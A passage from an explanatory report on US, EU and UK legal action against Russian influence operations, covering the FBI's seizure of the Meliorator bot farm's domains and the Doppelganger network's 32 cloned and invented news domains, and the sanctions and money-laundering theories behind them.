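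Agents next examined a Google account associated with the domains. It listed a recovery email address, which in turn listed another. That last address was created in December 2015, more than six years before the bot farm, and had a phone number attached. Talking Points Memo reports that the number belonged to one of the two RT employees in the tip, and CyberScoop identifies the person agents traced this way as Meliorator's lead developer. Agents also had to follow bitcoin payments, according to WORLD's *Russia using bots to spread misinformation on social media, DOJ says*.

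X, Namecheap and Google are all American companies, and each had to comply with an American court order, a tool the journalists in Slovakia did not have.

The trail is good evidence that an RT employee bought the domains, but it does not show FSB involvement. In the published accounts of the affidavits, the claims about the officer, his organisation and the Kremlin's approval all come from the other agency, whose sources outsiders cannot check.

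Two months later, a State Department fact sheet, which American Rhetoric reproduces, offered some support. It stated that in spring 2023 the Russian government had placed a unit with cyber capabilities and ties to Russian intelligence inside RT. CyberScoop's *US accuses RT, others of covert arms dealing, global influence operations* noted that the timing roughly matched the July affidavits, and that Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, attributed some of the government's evidence to RT employees. The fact sheet is weaker support than independent confirmation, since it and the affidavits come from the same government and may rest on the same intelligence.

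The two accounts also don't fully match. According to Talking Points Memo, the affidavit described the FSB's role as hidden from RT, whereas the State Department said that RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, and one of her deputies knew about the unit. Perhaps only RT's lower-ranking staff were unaware, or American officials had learned more by September, or the two accounts concern different organisations.

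Russia rejected the accusation. The state news agency RIA Novosti complained that Western governments present no evidence in such cases, which is wrong here because the affidavits cite registrations and phone records. RT's press service responded with a joke about Russians who enjoy working on their farms, and neither confirmed nor denied the findings. VOA quotes Simonyan boasting on Russian television that February about creating "information sources that are not connected with us". She was admitting to covert publishing, but she was talking about channels and did not clearly mean bots.

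### How buying a web address became a crime

To seize the domains, the government argued that buying them broke American sanctions law and that the payment for them was money laundering. It later made the same argument against Doppelganger.

The sanctioned body in this case was the FSB, which has been under US sanctions since December 2016. In 2021 the Treasury Department sanctioned a website called SouthFront for acting on the FSB's behalf, which was grounds for sanctions because the FSB was already sanctioned (Treasury Department, 2021). Namecheap thought its customer was in Lithuania, but according to the government, the customer was buying domains for an operation that served the FSB.

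IEEPA also forbids causing someone else to break its rules, so it covers the buyer in Moscow even though he was not an American and provided nothing to the FSB from the United States. By deceiving Namecheap, he caused an American company to supply a forbidden service.

*DOJ Disrupts Suspected Russian Bot Farm* (Morgan, 2024) reports that investigators alleged the RT editor had not obtained a licence from OFAC for the purchases. The buyer's identity mattered because OFAC had issued a general licence in April 2022 that let American companies keep supplying ordinary internet services to Russia, including domain registration. A Russian shopkeeper could lawfully have bought the same domain from the same seller under that licence.

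Violating sanctions is a crime only if it is wilful, meaning roughly that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The false name and disguised location suggest such knowledge, but someone could also have used them only to hide a bot farm from X, without thinking about sanctions. Prosecutors would have to rule out that explanation beyond reasonable doubt at a trial, whereas they needed only probable cause for a seizure warrant.

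The second part of the argument was that the payment for the domains amounted to money laundering. American money laundering law covers disguising the proceeds of a crime, but also sending money into the United States from abroad to promote certain crimes, including wilful violations of IEEPA. The money need not come from a crime, and the statute sets no minimum amount, so a payment of a few dollars for a domain can support an accusation that carries up to 20 years in prison. Courthouse News quotes the FBI agent's conclusion that the buyers had moved funds from abroad "with the intent to promote a specified unlawful activity".

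Prosecutors already had a sanctions violation, but adding laundering made it easier to justify seizing the domains. For many crimes, the government can confiscate the proceeds, but a domain that someone paid for is hard to describe as proceeds. The laundering laws cover any property "involved in" the offence, which much more easily includes a domain bought with an illegal payment.

The Justice Department made a different argument in October 2020, when a judge let the FBI seize 92 domains belonging to Liberty Front Press, a network that American officials linked to Iran. It argued that the domains were proceeds of violations of IEEPA and FARA. By May 2024 the department was using the laundering argument in a sanctions case over 12 other domains. The Justice Department (2024) used it again that September against Doppelganger, adding a trademark claim that would not have worked against Meliorator,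 whose domains did not imitate any brand. In 2026 the department cited the laundering statute to seize the domain of a suspected fraud site, so the method is not limited to propaganda.

A weakness in the Meliorator case is that, on the public facts, the first purchase of mlrtr.com was not for a sanctioned body. The developers obtained the domain in April 2022, but by the government's own account the FSB officer formed his organisation only in early 2023. RT itself was not on the US sanctions list at either time. The State Department sanctioned TV-Novosti, the company behind RT, in September 2024.

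Later payments fit the theory better. The second domain, otanmail.com, first appears in the FBI's records in June 2023, after the FSB had become involved. The owners of mlrtr.com would also have had to renew it each year. The FBI's records show that domain at a different server address from 22 to 27 April 2023, a year after its first appearance, before it moved back. Renewing a lapsed registration a few days late could produce that pattern, although the advisory gives no reason for the move. In its announcement, the US Department of Justice was careful to describe the violation as the FSB's "use" of the domains.

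The theory therefore depends on the FSB's role, for which the public evidence is weakest. Without that role, the FBI had shown only that employees of a state broadcaster bought domains under a false name and used them to deceive X. That might have broken other laws, but it would not have violated sanctions.

### Why this was not a case about speech

Any American could lawfully have posted the videos that the bots posted, and most of the published examples did not depend on a false statement of fact. The sanctions theory concerned only the purchase of the domains, so it would have applied regardless of what the bots posted.

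When the United States sanctioned RT's parent company, State Department officials told reporters that they were not acting because RT's staff knowingly spread propaganda, which they said free expression would still protect.

The government nevertheless cared because of the content. Gary Restaino, then the chief federal prosecutor in Arizona, said the ideas in public debate "should be generated by Americans, for Americans". This overstates the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Lamont* that Americans may receive propaganda from abroad. But his remark does show that officials chose a sanctions case because of what the accounts posted. A critic could fairly object that a law about payments lets the government act against speech it dislikes without defending that choice in court. The best reply is that the FSB is under sanctions for its own conduct and has no right to buy services from American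 companies for any purpose.

### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA has included a safeguard for speech, the Berman Amendment, since 1988. As broadened in 1994, it bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format or medium. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs and news wire feeds. A video made in Moscow is the kind of material Congress had in mind, even if a sanctioned organisation produced it.

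It is harder to tell whether the exemption also protects the services that carry information, though the word "indirectly" suggests that it sometimes does. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to stop American companies from providing internet hosting and other services to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, in *Marland v. Trump* and *TikTok v. Trump*, because they found that the government was probably regulating the videos indirectly by cutting off the means of sharing them. An operator who had lost a domain could make a similar argument.

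OFAC reads the exemption more narrowly, as covering material that already exists in finished form but not services that help a sanctioned person create or market something new. A federal appeals court accepted a version of that reading in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had dealt with Iranian companies and claimed his software was informational material.

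Meliorator is an easier case for the government than TikTok was. The domains mlrtr.com and otanmail.com received confirmation codes and gave the developers an address for their software. Nobody went to them to read or watch anything. The FBI removed no article or video when it redirected them, and Putin's speeches stayed available. The operators could still argue that the seizure restricted their posts indirectly, since they needed the codes to open accounts. But they lost a way of pretending to be hundreds of Americans, which is much further from "informational materials" than a film or a newspaper is.

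The exemption creates more difficulty when the seized domain is itself a publication. In 2023 the Justice Department (2023) relied on IEEPA when it sought to seize 13 domains, several of them belonging to Al-Manar, the television station of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. Seizing a station's domain directly interrupts access to what it publishes. The cloned news sites in the Doppelganger case raise the same problem.

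A judge who issues a warrant has heard only from the government, so a signed warrant does not settle the question of the exemption. A court would rule on it after hearing both sides only if a domain's owner contested the seizure, which requires filing a claim in an American court and explaining who bought the domain and why. A foreign media company might do that, but the man who posed as a Lithuanian to buy mlrtr.com has a strong reason not to, because he would have to reveal who he is.

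### The accounts were searched, not seized

The warrants let the FBI seize the two domains and search the 968 X accounts, but news reports often mistakenly describe the operation as a seizure of the accounts. CyberScoop reported that the government had seized "hundreds of social media accounts" along with the domains, and Defense One's *US, allies take down Kremlin-backed AI bot farm* (2024) reported that the authorities had seized some of the 968. SiliconANGLE (2024) pointed out the mistake on the day of the announcement.

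In a search of this kind, a judge orders the company to give investigators an account's records and contents. The search does not remove the account, so its owner can keep posting unless the company intervenes. X had found and suspended a significant number of the bots before the government acted, and it then suspended the rest for breaking its terms of service. The US Department of Justice did not say how many accounts were in each group, so the public record does not show how many were still active in July 2024.

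A court order to close the 968 X accounts would have raised the First Amendment questions that prosecutors had avoided by going after the domains. X could close the accounts without an order because a private company may enforce its own rules against fake accounts. That is why the Justice Department stressed that X had acted voluntarily. On 26 June 2024, the day before the Arizona warrants, the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about officials who urged platforms to remove posts. It ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and so left open how much pressure the government may apply before a platform's decision counts as government censorship.

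The combination worked because each step covered a gap in the others. X could close the accounts it knew about, but the operators would still have had plenty of email addresses for opening new ones. The FBI's warrants allowed it to seize the domains but not to remove posts. The advisory described the software to other platforms in case its developers moved to them next, and recommended that they check more carefully whether a person had opened and was running each account.

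### Nobody named and nobody charged

The Justice Department did not name Individual A, Individual B or the FSB officer. Under its policy, prosecutors should avoid publicly identifying people they have not charged, because those people would have no trial in which to clear their names. Defense One suggested a name for Individual A based on a job title on RT's website, but this is poor evidence because RT had several deputy editors-in-chief.

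Later sanctions have not settled the matter. In September 2024 OFAC sanctioned two RT deputy editors-in-chief and accused one of them of acting for the FSB, but the Treasury Department's announcement, *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response*, did not mention Meliorator or connect either of them to Individual A. OFAC also sanctioned the leader of RaHDit, a pro-Kremlin hacking group. He was an FSB officer when he took charge of the group, and he dealt directly with RT employees and the presidential administration. He and RaHDit resemble the FSB officer and private organisation described in the affidavits, but American officials do not appear to have said that they are the same.

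Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over Meliorator either. The charges they brought against two RT employees in September 2024 concerned a separate scheme. The US Department of Justice described the investigation as ongoing in its July announcement, and Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *US Department of Justice investigation into covert Russian Government operated social media*, still lists the case as under investigation. There could be a sealed indictment, since prosecutors sometimes keep one secret in the hope that a suspect will travel.

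In April 2024 Congress extended the time limit for bringing sanctions cases from five years to ten, so prosecutors could charge someone over a 2023 payment for the domains as late as 2033.

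## Seizing 32 domains from the Doppelganger network

On 4 September 2024, eight weeks after the Meliorator announcement, American prosecutors said they were seizing 32 more domains. Unlike Meliorator's two domains, these led to articles, and this time the prosecutors named the people they held responsible. The US Department of Justice published an FBI agent's affidavit with its exhibits, 277 pages in all, including internal papers of the Moscow contractor SDA.

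To get the warrant, the agent had to link domains bought under false names to contractors in Moscow, and those contractors to someone under US sanctions. Some of these links are much better documented than others.

### Copied newspapers and invented ones

Doppelganger had two branches. In one, SDA and Structura, a technology company in an adjacent building in Moscow, copied the websites of real news organisations. Ilya Gambashidze founded both companies and led SDA, while Nikolai Tupikin led Structura. In the other branch, ANO Dialog, an organisation headed by Vladimir Tabak, invented its own news brands. According to VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, the Russian presidential administration and Moscow's city government supervised ANO Dialog's creation in 2019.

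Of the 32 domains, 13 imitated existing outlets and 19 carried other names. Five of the 13 copied German publications, four American ones and two French newspapers. The other two copied the Russian media group RBK and the Ukrainian newspaper *Ukrainska Pravda*.

A copied page had the original's layout, logo and slogan, and the name and photograph of one of the outlet's real journalists. Its menu and other links led to the genuine site. According to DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024), a study of the American-facing sites, the operators put *Washington Post* reporter Loveday Morris's name on articles urging the United States to abandon Ukraine. Another article under her name claimed that the Democrats could win the 2024 election only through large-scale fraud.

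Each of ANO Dialog's brands targeted a particular audience. Warfare Insider covered military news, Le Vinaigre covered French scandals, and Holy Land Herald posed as an Israeli site for English-speaking readers. MyPride appeared to support gay and transgender Americans, but DFRLab found that its headlines included one about the "infiltration" of LGBTQ propaganda into television.

The branches shared material. Meta found one article about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, on fake *Guardian*, ANSA and *Spiegel* pages on the same day, in three languages. It also appeared on RRN, ANO Dialog's best-known brand. The FBI agent took this overlap as a sign that the companies coordinated closely, a point that later mattered to the sanctions argument.

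### How a reader reached a copied page

Anyone who typed washingtonpost.pm into a browser got a blank page or an error. The copy appeared only at a longer address for a particular article, which search engines generally did not list, so readers needed a link from the operators. Sometimes a persona posing as an American posted the long link in a comment on a social media post. The operators also bought advertisements that led to the articles.

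The agent believed they distributed articles this way to keep readers from noticing that the site was not genuine. It probably also helped them evade moderators, since an employee who checked a complaint by visiting the bare address would have found nothing there.

SDA's papers suggest that posting links in comments had limited success. In a plan for France and Germany, its staff warned that mass posting of links to their own sites was ineffective because platforms treated links to little-cited sites as spam and deleted the comments, which also exposed the sites. The plan instead called for 1,000 comments a day in each country, with memes, articles from online media and provocative statements by well-known influencers. This contradicts emptywheel's *The Doppelgänger Dossier* (2024), a blogger's guide to the exhibits, which describes the plan as instructions for linking back to the fake sites.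 The commenting operation SDA proposed would need accounts rather than domains, so a domain seizure would barely affect it.

### What AI did

The affidavit's clearest allegation about AI is the agent's conclusion that the network's operators had apparently used it to make images and videos for negative advertisements about American politicians. The FBI obtained Meta's records with a warrant and linked the network to Facebook pages with names such as CNN California and California BBC. The operators paid for Facebook advertisements with credit cards issued by American financial institutions.

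Records from OpenAI showed that the operators had also bought several accounts for services such as ChatGPT to write and edit articles and comments for RRN and other sites. DFRLab found that the fake *Washington Post* site carried an AI-generated picture of President Biden losing a race to Donald Trump.

Officials described AI's role more strongly than the affidavit does. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation* quotes Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, on the operations' "reliance on cutting-edge AI". The affidavit discusses AI in only a few paragraphs and does not estimate how many articles or advertisements AI produced. At least 27 invoices show that SDA was still paying for translations. This evidence better fits the description given by Lisa Kaplan, chief executive of the online risk management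 company Alethea, who told SC Media that the use of generative AI in influence operations had "so far been limited".

### Kiriyenko's instructions

The main evidence of Kremlin control is Gambashidze's notes on meetings at the presidential administration in 2022 and 2023. Eight of them mention "SVK", the initials of Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko.

At a meeting on 16 April 2022, seven weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, SVK responded to proposed propaganda topics. Gambashidze recorded SVK's verdicts, which included "well received" and "need to work". SVK told the group it needed two mechanisms to be effective: a "nuclear psychosis", based on the claim that the United States was preparing Europe for a big war with Russia, and exaggeration.

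In July 2022 the participants had persuaded him to cover five countries, but he changed his mind and called the task impossible. They decided to concentrate on Germany because they considered Germans "more dependent than the French". At another meeting that month, an official whom the agent identified as Sofia Zakharova ordered websites that would tell Germans "the truth". Another participant suggested inventing a story about an American soldier raping a German woman.

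By August the group was submitting articles to SVK's office, and Gambashidze noted that three had been well received. A note from January 2023 records that they had "reported to the President about the project"; the agent took "the President" to mean Vladimir Putin. Another note from that month includes the line "They are expecting fake news from us every day."

The contractor's notes are good evidence that Kiriyenko directed the campaign in its first year. A contractor might exaggerate his access to powerful people to win business, but he would have little reason to record in working notes that an invented patron had cut the project back. The agent described no notes from after April 2023, so they cannot show who approved a particular purchase in 2024.

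### Connecting the companies to the addresses

SDA's translation invoices connect the company directly to the copied sites. One invoice, dated 18 December 2023, lists six files whose names match articles on washingtonpost.pm or fox-news.in. SDA also kept a summary of 15 publications about Doppelganger under a heading about foreign countermeasures. It treated the publications as proof that the project was effective, which strongly suggests that the company took part in it.

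The buyers of the domains were harder to identify. The agent described four false identities they had used to lease dozens of copied domains from American companies. Most of the domains were no longer active by 2024. The buyers used email addresses with invented details, and the user of one identity worked through at least three layers of rented servers. Most logins for the four identities fell roughly within Moscow business hours.

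Three of the four paid in cryptocurrency, and the fourth did so for some purchases. The FBI traced the payments through a cluster of digital wallets as far as an exchange account held by a Russian man, whom the affidavit calls Konstantin. When American investigators interviewed him in March 2024, he said that he moved money for other people, did not communicate with them directly and did not know where the money came from.

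Some of the copied domains had a weaker payment trail. For nine of the 32, the buyer had paid with credit cards that American banks had issued to an American company with employees in Russia. The money laundering charge requires money to enter the United States from abroad. The agent inferred that someone in Russia had either sent the company money beforehand or paid off the cards later, but did not describe a record of either transfer.

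ANO Dialog's staff were more careless. The FBI examined the email addresses behind the network's OpenAI accounts and found one that was linked by cookies to 37 others. Cookies are small files that websites leave in a browser, and a link between two accounts means that somebody has probably used both on the same device. Almost all of the 37 addresses resembled the names of the network's sites, including Holy Land Herald, MyPride and Le Vinaigre, which were supposed to be unrelated. The owner of the email account used for OpenAI had chosen Russian as its language and given a Russian phone number.

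### Plans for American voters

SDA's papers include several proposals aimed at the United States. The most detailed, the Good Old U.S.A. Project, dates from the autumn of 2023. It sought to convince Americans that their government should deal with problems at home instead of "wasting money" on Ukraine. According to emptywheel, its goal was to raise opposition to supporting Ukraine from 41% to 51%.

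The project targeted voters in six swing states, Americans of Hispanic descent, American Jews and video game players. SDA planned to publish what it called "bogus stories disguised as newsworthy events" and promote them through advertising. Facebook's advertising tools would show how people reacted, and a team with a network of bots would then steer the comments.

The Justice Department replaced the names of parties and candidates in the published translations with labels such as "U.S. Political Party B". The blog emptywheel inferred from the context that the favoured party was the Republicans and its candidate was Trump. That seems right, since one of the plans discusses a candidate who was building a border wall.

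| Project | Method | Stated target |
|---|---|---|
| Good Old U.S.A. | False stories, targeted advertising, influencers and comments | A majority opposed to supporting Ukraine |
| Guerrilla Media Campaign | Posts, memes and videos in the style of Fox News on eight divisive topics | American opinion, through the polarisation of society |
| U.S. Social Media Influencers Network | 200 accounts on X, two active and two dormant in each state | One million followers within a year |
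| "México no perdona" ("Mexico does not forgive") | Stirring up hostility between Mexico and the United States | The 2024 presidential election |
| Outreach in Israel | Four articles, 20 posts and 300 comments a day | Israeli opinion and, through it, Jewish voters in America |

The guerrilla plan advised staff to use as little fake news and as much realistic information as possible, and to repeat that the official media would never report this information. Such content is difficult to prohibit because many of the individual statements would be true.

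These documents are evidence of intent, not results. SDA was selling its services to officials, so it had a motive to promise large numbers, and the affidavit does not establish that it carried out each plan. Merrick Garland, then attorney general, said the Kremlin had created a planning document about securing its preferred election result, but the agent attributed the plans for the United States to SDA.

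Parts of the work went ahead, including the advertisements and the copied American sites. Audience sizes varied widely. DFRLab found that some posts on MyPride's companion Instagram account had more than 500,000 views, apparently because its memes attracted people. Holy Land Herald's companion account posted few memes and drew far less engagement.

### What the March 2024 sanctions changed

On 20 March 2024, OFAC put SDA, Structura, Gambashidze and Tupikin on the US sanctions list. After that, leasing or renewing a domain from an American company for their benefit required a licence, which none of them obtained. An unlicensed payment for a domain could support the sanctions and money laundering argument that the FBI had used against Meliorator.

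Leases from before March 2024 could also count as violations. OFAC had listed Kiriyenko in March 2021, before the operation began, so leasing a domain for his benefit was already prohibited. But prosecutors had to prove that he was behind the operation, which made Gambashidze's notes essential to the legal argument as well as to the attribution. For leases after March 2024, prosecutors could instead point to a benefit for SDA itself.

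The affidavit has good records of payments after that date. Between 20 May and 1 July 2024, the operators paid Namecheap about $179 to lease or renew ten of the seized domains. But all ten belonged to the invented brands, whose operator, ANO Dialog, was not yet under US sanctions. The March listings therefore helped the government's case only if SDA also benefited from those sites. The shared articles are evidence that it did, but Kiriyenko's control of both branches is the simpler argument.

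The violation must be wilful, so someone in Moscow might claim in his defence that he had never heard of the US sanctions list. To rule that out, FBI agents interviewed a relative of Gambashidze who is a US citizen on the day of the listing and told the relative about the sanctions. At a second interview two weeks later, the relative confirmed having discussed them with Gambashidze, who knew about the listing and had responded that "what they say about me is not completely true".

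The timing suggests that the agents wanted a record of what Gambashidze knew before the next renewals were due. If he ever stood trial, the relative could testify about the conversation, because American courts generally allow prosecutors to use a defendant's own statements against him. The conversation would show that he knew of the sanctions, but prosecutors would still have to prove that he had a part in later purchases and understood that they were unlawful.

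### The trademark ground

The government's second argument was that some of the sites used counterfeit trademarks. Congress created this offence for dealers in fake goods and services. Prosecutors must show that someone knowingly used a mark identical to, or almost indistinguishable from, one on the federal trademark register. The mark must also appear on the same kind of goods or services as the original, in a way likely to confuse people.

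The agent made this claim about four of the seized domains: washingtonpost.pm, fox-news.in, fox-news.top and forward.pw, which copied the Jewish American newspaper *Forward*. The affidavit also discusses washingtonpost.ltd, but the warrant did not cover it. The *Washington Post* had registered its name, logo and slogan, "Democracy Dies in Darkness". The agent did not make the same claim about the European newspapers.

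The hardest element to prove is that the operators were "trafficking", which means supplying the goods or services for commercial advantage or financial gain. Readers paid nothing for the fake articles, but the law defines financial gain to include the expected receipt of anything of value, so payment from a client would probably qualify. The agent ended this part of the argument by noting that SDA and Structura worked for the Russian government. A defence lawyer could answer that the government was paying for propaganda and not for the *Post*'s logo.

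Trademark law may have been the stronger basis for seizing two of the domains, although the agent called it secondary. A Finnish company sold both washingtonpost.pm and forward.pw. A French organisation administers .pm addresses, and a company in Palau administers .pw. The sanctions argument requires somebody in the United States to have supplied a service, and the affidavit identifies no American company in either sale. The counterfeiting argument works without a US supplier because the fake pages were available to American readers.

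The 19 domains with other names did not copy a registered American trademark, so the case against them depended entirely on sanctions and money laundering. Their seizure is also the hardest to reconcile with the legal exemption for informational materials. Unlike washingtonpost.pm, which impersonated a newspaper, MyPride was a publication that hid its owner, and seizing its address cut readers off from it.

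### How the FBI took the addresses

The government obtained the affidavit on 30 August, according to emptywheel, and the agent asked the court to keep it sealed because advance notice would have let the operators move their sites. The warrant ordered companies to lock each domain so that nobody could transfer it, then direct its visitors to FBI servers. By 5 September, rrn.media displayed a seizure notice, according to a screenshot in DFRLab's *the Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024). The domains stay locked until a court decides in forfeiture proceedings whether the government may keep them.

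The FBI could approach a registrar, which sells domain names, or a registry, which administers every domain name with a particular ending, such as .com, whichever registrar sold it.

| Company | Role in the warrant | Location given | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Digital | Registry | Washington State | 11 |
| Namecheap | Registrar | Arizona | 6 |
| VeriSign | Registry | Virginia | 6 |
| NameSilo | Registrar | Arizona | 2 |
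| GoDaddy | Registrar for two, registry for one | Arizona | 3 |
| Tucows | Registrar | Washington State | 2 |
| Micronesia Investment and Development Corporation | Registry | Palau | 1 |
| Sarek Oy | Registry, though elsewhere the affidavit calls it the registrar | Finland | 1 |

Seizing a domain through its registry works even if the owner switches to a foreign registrar. Bild.work had moved to a Japanese registrar in February 2024, but GoDaddy still administered .work and could redirect the domain. The FBI used the same method for waronfakes.com, a pro-Kremlin site posing as a fact-checker. An overseas company had sold that domain, but VeriSign, which runs .com, is in Virginia.

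An American judge cannot ordinarily compel foreign companies, such as those in Palau and Finland, to act abroad. US law lets prosecutors send a seizure warrant to the other country's authorities under a treaty, and companies sometimes cooperate voluntarily. This may be one reason the US Department of Justice described the seizure as "ongoing" when announcing it.

The operators probably lost fewer than 32 domains in the seizure. The agent wrote that the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* appeared to have already taken over one of the copied domains. The only domain on the list with its name is sueddeutsche.co, so the FBI seems to have seized a domain that the newspaper had recovered. The fake *Le Monde* and *Le Parisien* domains had moved to Nameshield, a French registrar that specialises in protecting brands. The agent attributed those transfers to the operators, but the newspapers may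 have taken over those domains too.

### Replacements and sites outside the warrant

Redirecting a domain leaves the operators with the site's articles and design, which they can put at another address for a few dollars. They had done this repeatedly before September 2024.

VIGINUM publicly linked rrn.world to the Doppelganger network on 19 July 2023. Seven days later, someone using a false name and an address in Oregon leased rrn.media, which carried the same logo and continued the same coverage. The operators also kept rrn.world until about July 2024, when they lost control of it. Unknown people renamed the site Rotten Reliable News and used it to publish information about Doppelganger, much of it accurate, according to the FBI agent.

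The American brands also changed web addresses. In April 2024 the cybersecurity company Mandiant named four sites aimed at American audiences: Election Watch, Spicy Conspiracy, 50 States of Lie and Dragonfly Times, a site about relations with China. By the time of the affidavit, the addresses Mandiant had listed were inactive, and all four brands were active at new ones.

The warrant covered only two of those four replacements, the new addresses of 50 States of Lie and the China site. It left out electionwatch.io and spicyconspiracy.io, although the agent described both as active and linked them to the network. The FBI may have lacked purchase records for these two, since the affidavit traces the leases of the other replacements but not of these. A technical obstacle seems less likely, because the same warrant ordered Identity Digital, which administers .io, to redirect two other .io addresses.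 The seizure therefore did not include Election Watch, a site about American elections, two months before the presidential vote.

DFRLab attributed Cropmarket Chronicles, another site outside the warrant, to Doppelganger. The site claimed to cover farming in Texas but mostly published partisan articles about subjects such as migration and gun control, some adapted from American and Chinese media.

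The agent also described two copied sites that were not in the warrant, delfi.top and dailymail.top, as apparently still active and under SDA's control. The operators had moved dailymail.top, a copy of the British *Daily Mail*, from Namecheap to the Chinese company Alibaba in October 2023. A Chinese company also runs the .top registry, so the FBI had no American registrar or registry to send an order to.

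## Placing operators and their companies under sanctions

The FBI could redirect a web address only when an American company sold or administered it, but a government can sanction people who have never dealt with one of its companies. Between July 2023 and November 2026, the EU, the United States and Britain sanctioned the companies behind Doppelganger and their leaders, and then dozens of their writers, analysts and commenters.

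### How a designation is made

In the United States, the president declares a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and signs an executive order that sets out whom the Treasury may sanction. Some orders cover particular conduct, such as interfering in an American election. Most also cover anyone who acts for a sanctioned person, and any organisation that a sanctioned person owns or controls. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) collects evidence, which may include classified intelligence, that a target meets at least one of these criteria. OFAC doesn't warn the target, because that would leave time to move money.

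In Britain, the foreign secretary decides whom to sanction and publishes a short statement of reasons. In the EU, the foreign policy chief or a member state proposes names. The member states must agree unanimously, so a single government can block a name. The Council then publishes the names and reasons in the EU's Official Journal.

EU listings expire unless the member states renew them. In October 2026 they extended their sanctions over Russia's destabilising activities by a year, to 9 October 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s hybrid activities* (2026). American and British listings last until the government or a court removes them.

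### What a listing forbids and whom it binds

The Treasury explained the American sanctions rules when it listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (announcement reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*). Anyone in the United States who holds a listed person's property must freeze it and report it to OFAC. Americans may not give the person money, goods or services, or accept any from them, unless OFAC grants a licence or the law makes an exception. An American who edited videos for SDA without pay would therefore break the rules. OFAC can fine people and companies for honest mistakes, but a criminal conviction requires wilfulness.

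The freeze also covers any company in which listed people together own at least half. This rule covers shell companies, but it depends on ownership, and influence operations often work through nonprofits, such as ANO Dialog and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which have no shareholders. OFAC had to list ANO Dialog's subsidiary by name.

American sanctions apply to US citizens and companies everywhere, and to anyone else while in the United States. They also cover payments that pass through an American bank, as many international dollar transfers do. Foreigners are also prohibited from causing an American to violate sanctions, and the FBI relied on this prohibition for its domain seizures. A foreign bank that handles significant business for certain listed people can be cut off from the American financial system.

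EU sanctions apply to EU citizens and companies, and to any business that others do in the EU. The entry ban does not require member states to turn away their own citizens, so Chay Bowes, an Irish correspondent for RT whom the EU sanctioned in November 2026, can still return to Ireland, although any money he has there is frozen.

American and European sanctions rules do not bind banks in Moscow, so the Russian presidential administration can still fund SDA, and SDA can still pay salaries in roubles.

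### From the companies to their employees

| Date | Listed by | Doppelganger operators on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2023 | EU | SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog and Gambashidze, among seven people and five entities |
| 20 March 2024 | US | SDA, Structura, Gambashidze and Tupikin |
| 4 September 2024 | US | ANO Dialog, its subsidiary ANO Dialog Regions and Tabak |
| 28 October 2024 | UK | SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog, Gambashidze, Tupikin and Andrey Perla |
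| 16 December 2024 | EU | Tupikin and the Kremlin official Sofia Zakharova |
| 20 May 2025 | UK | 14 SDA employees |
| 11 May 2026 | UK | 49 SDA employees, Tabak and another senior ANO Dialog employee |
| 16 November 2026 | EU | SDA, for the second time, and 24 employees, including Perla |

The EU acted first, listing SDA and Structura in July 2023 along with the Institute of the Russian Diaspora and InfoRos, a news agency that European governments connect to the GRU. Some later accounts misdate the listing. The Record's *UK sanctions Russians over anti-Ukrainian disinformation campaigns*, for example, puts it in August.

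OFAC's March 2024 sanctions listing for Gambashidze included two cryptocurrency addresses. Exchanges can use published addresses to identify which payments to block, which may matter more than the asset freeze for someone with no American bank account.

The sanctions listings of 4 September 2024 covered ten people and two entities, according to the law firm Willkie's *U.S. government responds to Russia’s interference in the 2024 presidential election* (2024). Six of the people worked for RT, three belonged to the hacking group RaHDit, and the tenth was Tabak, ANO Dialog's director. The two entities were ANO Dialog and its subsidiary.

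The Treasury accused ANO Dialog and the subsidiary of using deepfakes to develop disinformation campaigns. It said the campaigns included fake social media posts with counterfeit documents, meant to provoke an emotional reaction. But it did not identify a specific deepfake, so outsiders cannot check the accusation. The FBI affidavit published that day does not describe cloned voices or faces either.

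Britain followed in October 2024. The UK government's *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors* accused SDA of trying to incite protests against Ukraine across Europe. At that point Britain had listed only three people from the Doppelganger companies, all senior. Its two later rounds of sanctions covered ordinary employees. The second also included ANO Strategic Communications Caspian 2030, which the UK government describes as a new vehicle for SDA's interference in former Soviet countries.

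In its headline, The Insider presented the EU's November 2026 sanctions list as following its own investigations, the largest of which appeared that October. Its reporting may have helped, but Britain had already sanctioned most of the employees by then, so European governments had other evidence about them.

### What the EU's newer regime adds

The EU first listed SDA in 2023, under the sanctions it adopted over the war in Ukraine. Officials therefore had to show that SDA's work undermined or threatened Ukraine. That was easy for articles opposing military aid, but the requirement was poorly suited to interference in a French or German election.

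In October 2024 the EU created a separate sanctions regime for Russia's destabilising activities. It covers actions that undermine democracy, the rule of law, stability or security in the EU or its member states. The Council of the EU says it can also cover manipulation aimed at international organisations and other countries. The first list, in December 2024, had 16 people and three entities.

In May 2025 the EU widened the sanctions regime beyond people and organisations. European Pravda's *EU Council reveals details of personal sanctions* (2025) reports that the Council can now target ships, aircraft, property and communication equipment connected to destabilising activities. The Council can also act against banks and cryptocurrency companies that are directly or indirectly involved, and suspend broadcasts in the EU by media under the Russian leadership's control.

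The second listing changes little for SDA immediately, since the EU had already frozen its assets. But Martin points out that the newer regime would let the EU ban transactions involving SDA's servers and network equipment. The EU could then forbid a European hosting company to deal with a particular server, whoever claimed to be renting it. That would help against an operation whose staff rent servers under false names, provided investigators found the server. The second listing would also keep SDA under sanctions for what it did in Europe if a peace settlement led the EU to lift its Ukraine sanctions.

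British listings still depend on a link to Ukraine. When Britain listed the 49 SDA employees in May 2026, the government's press release highlighted SDA's plans to influence politics in Armenia. But the formal reasons for listing the staff refer to destabilising Ukraine, the legal ground Britain used.

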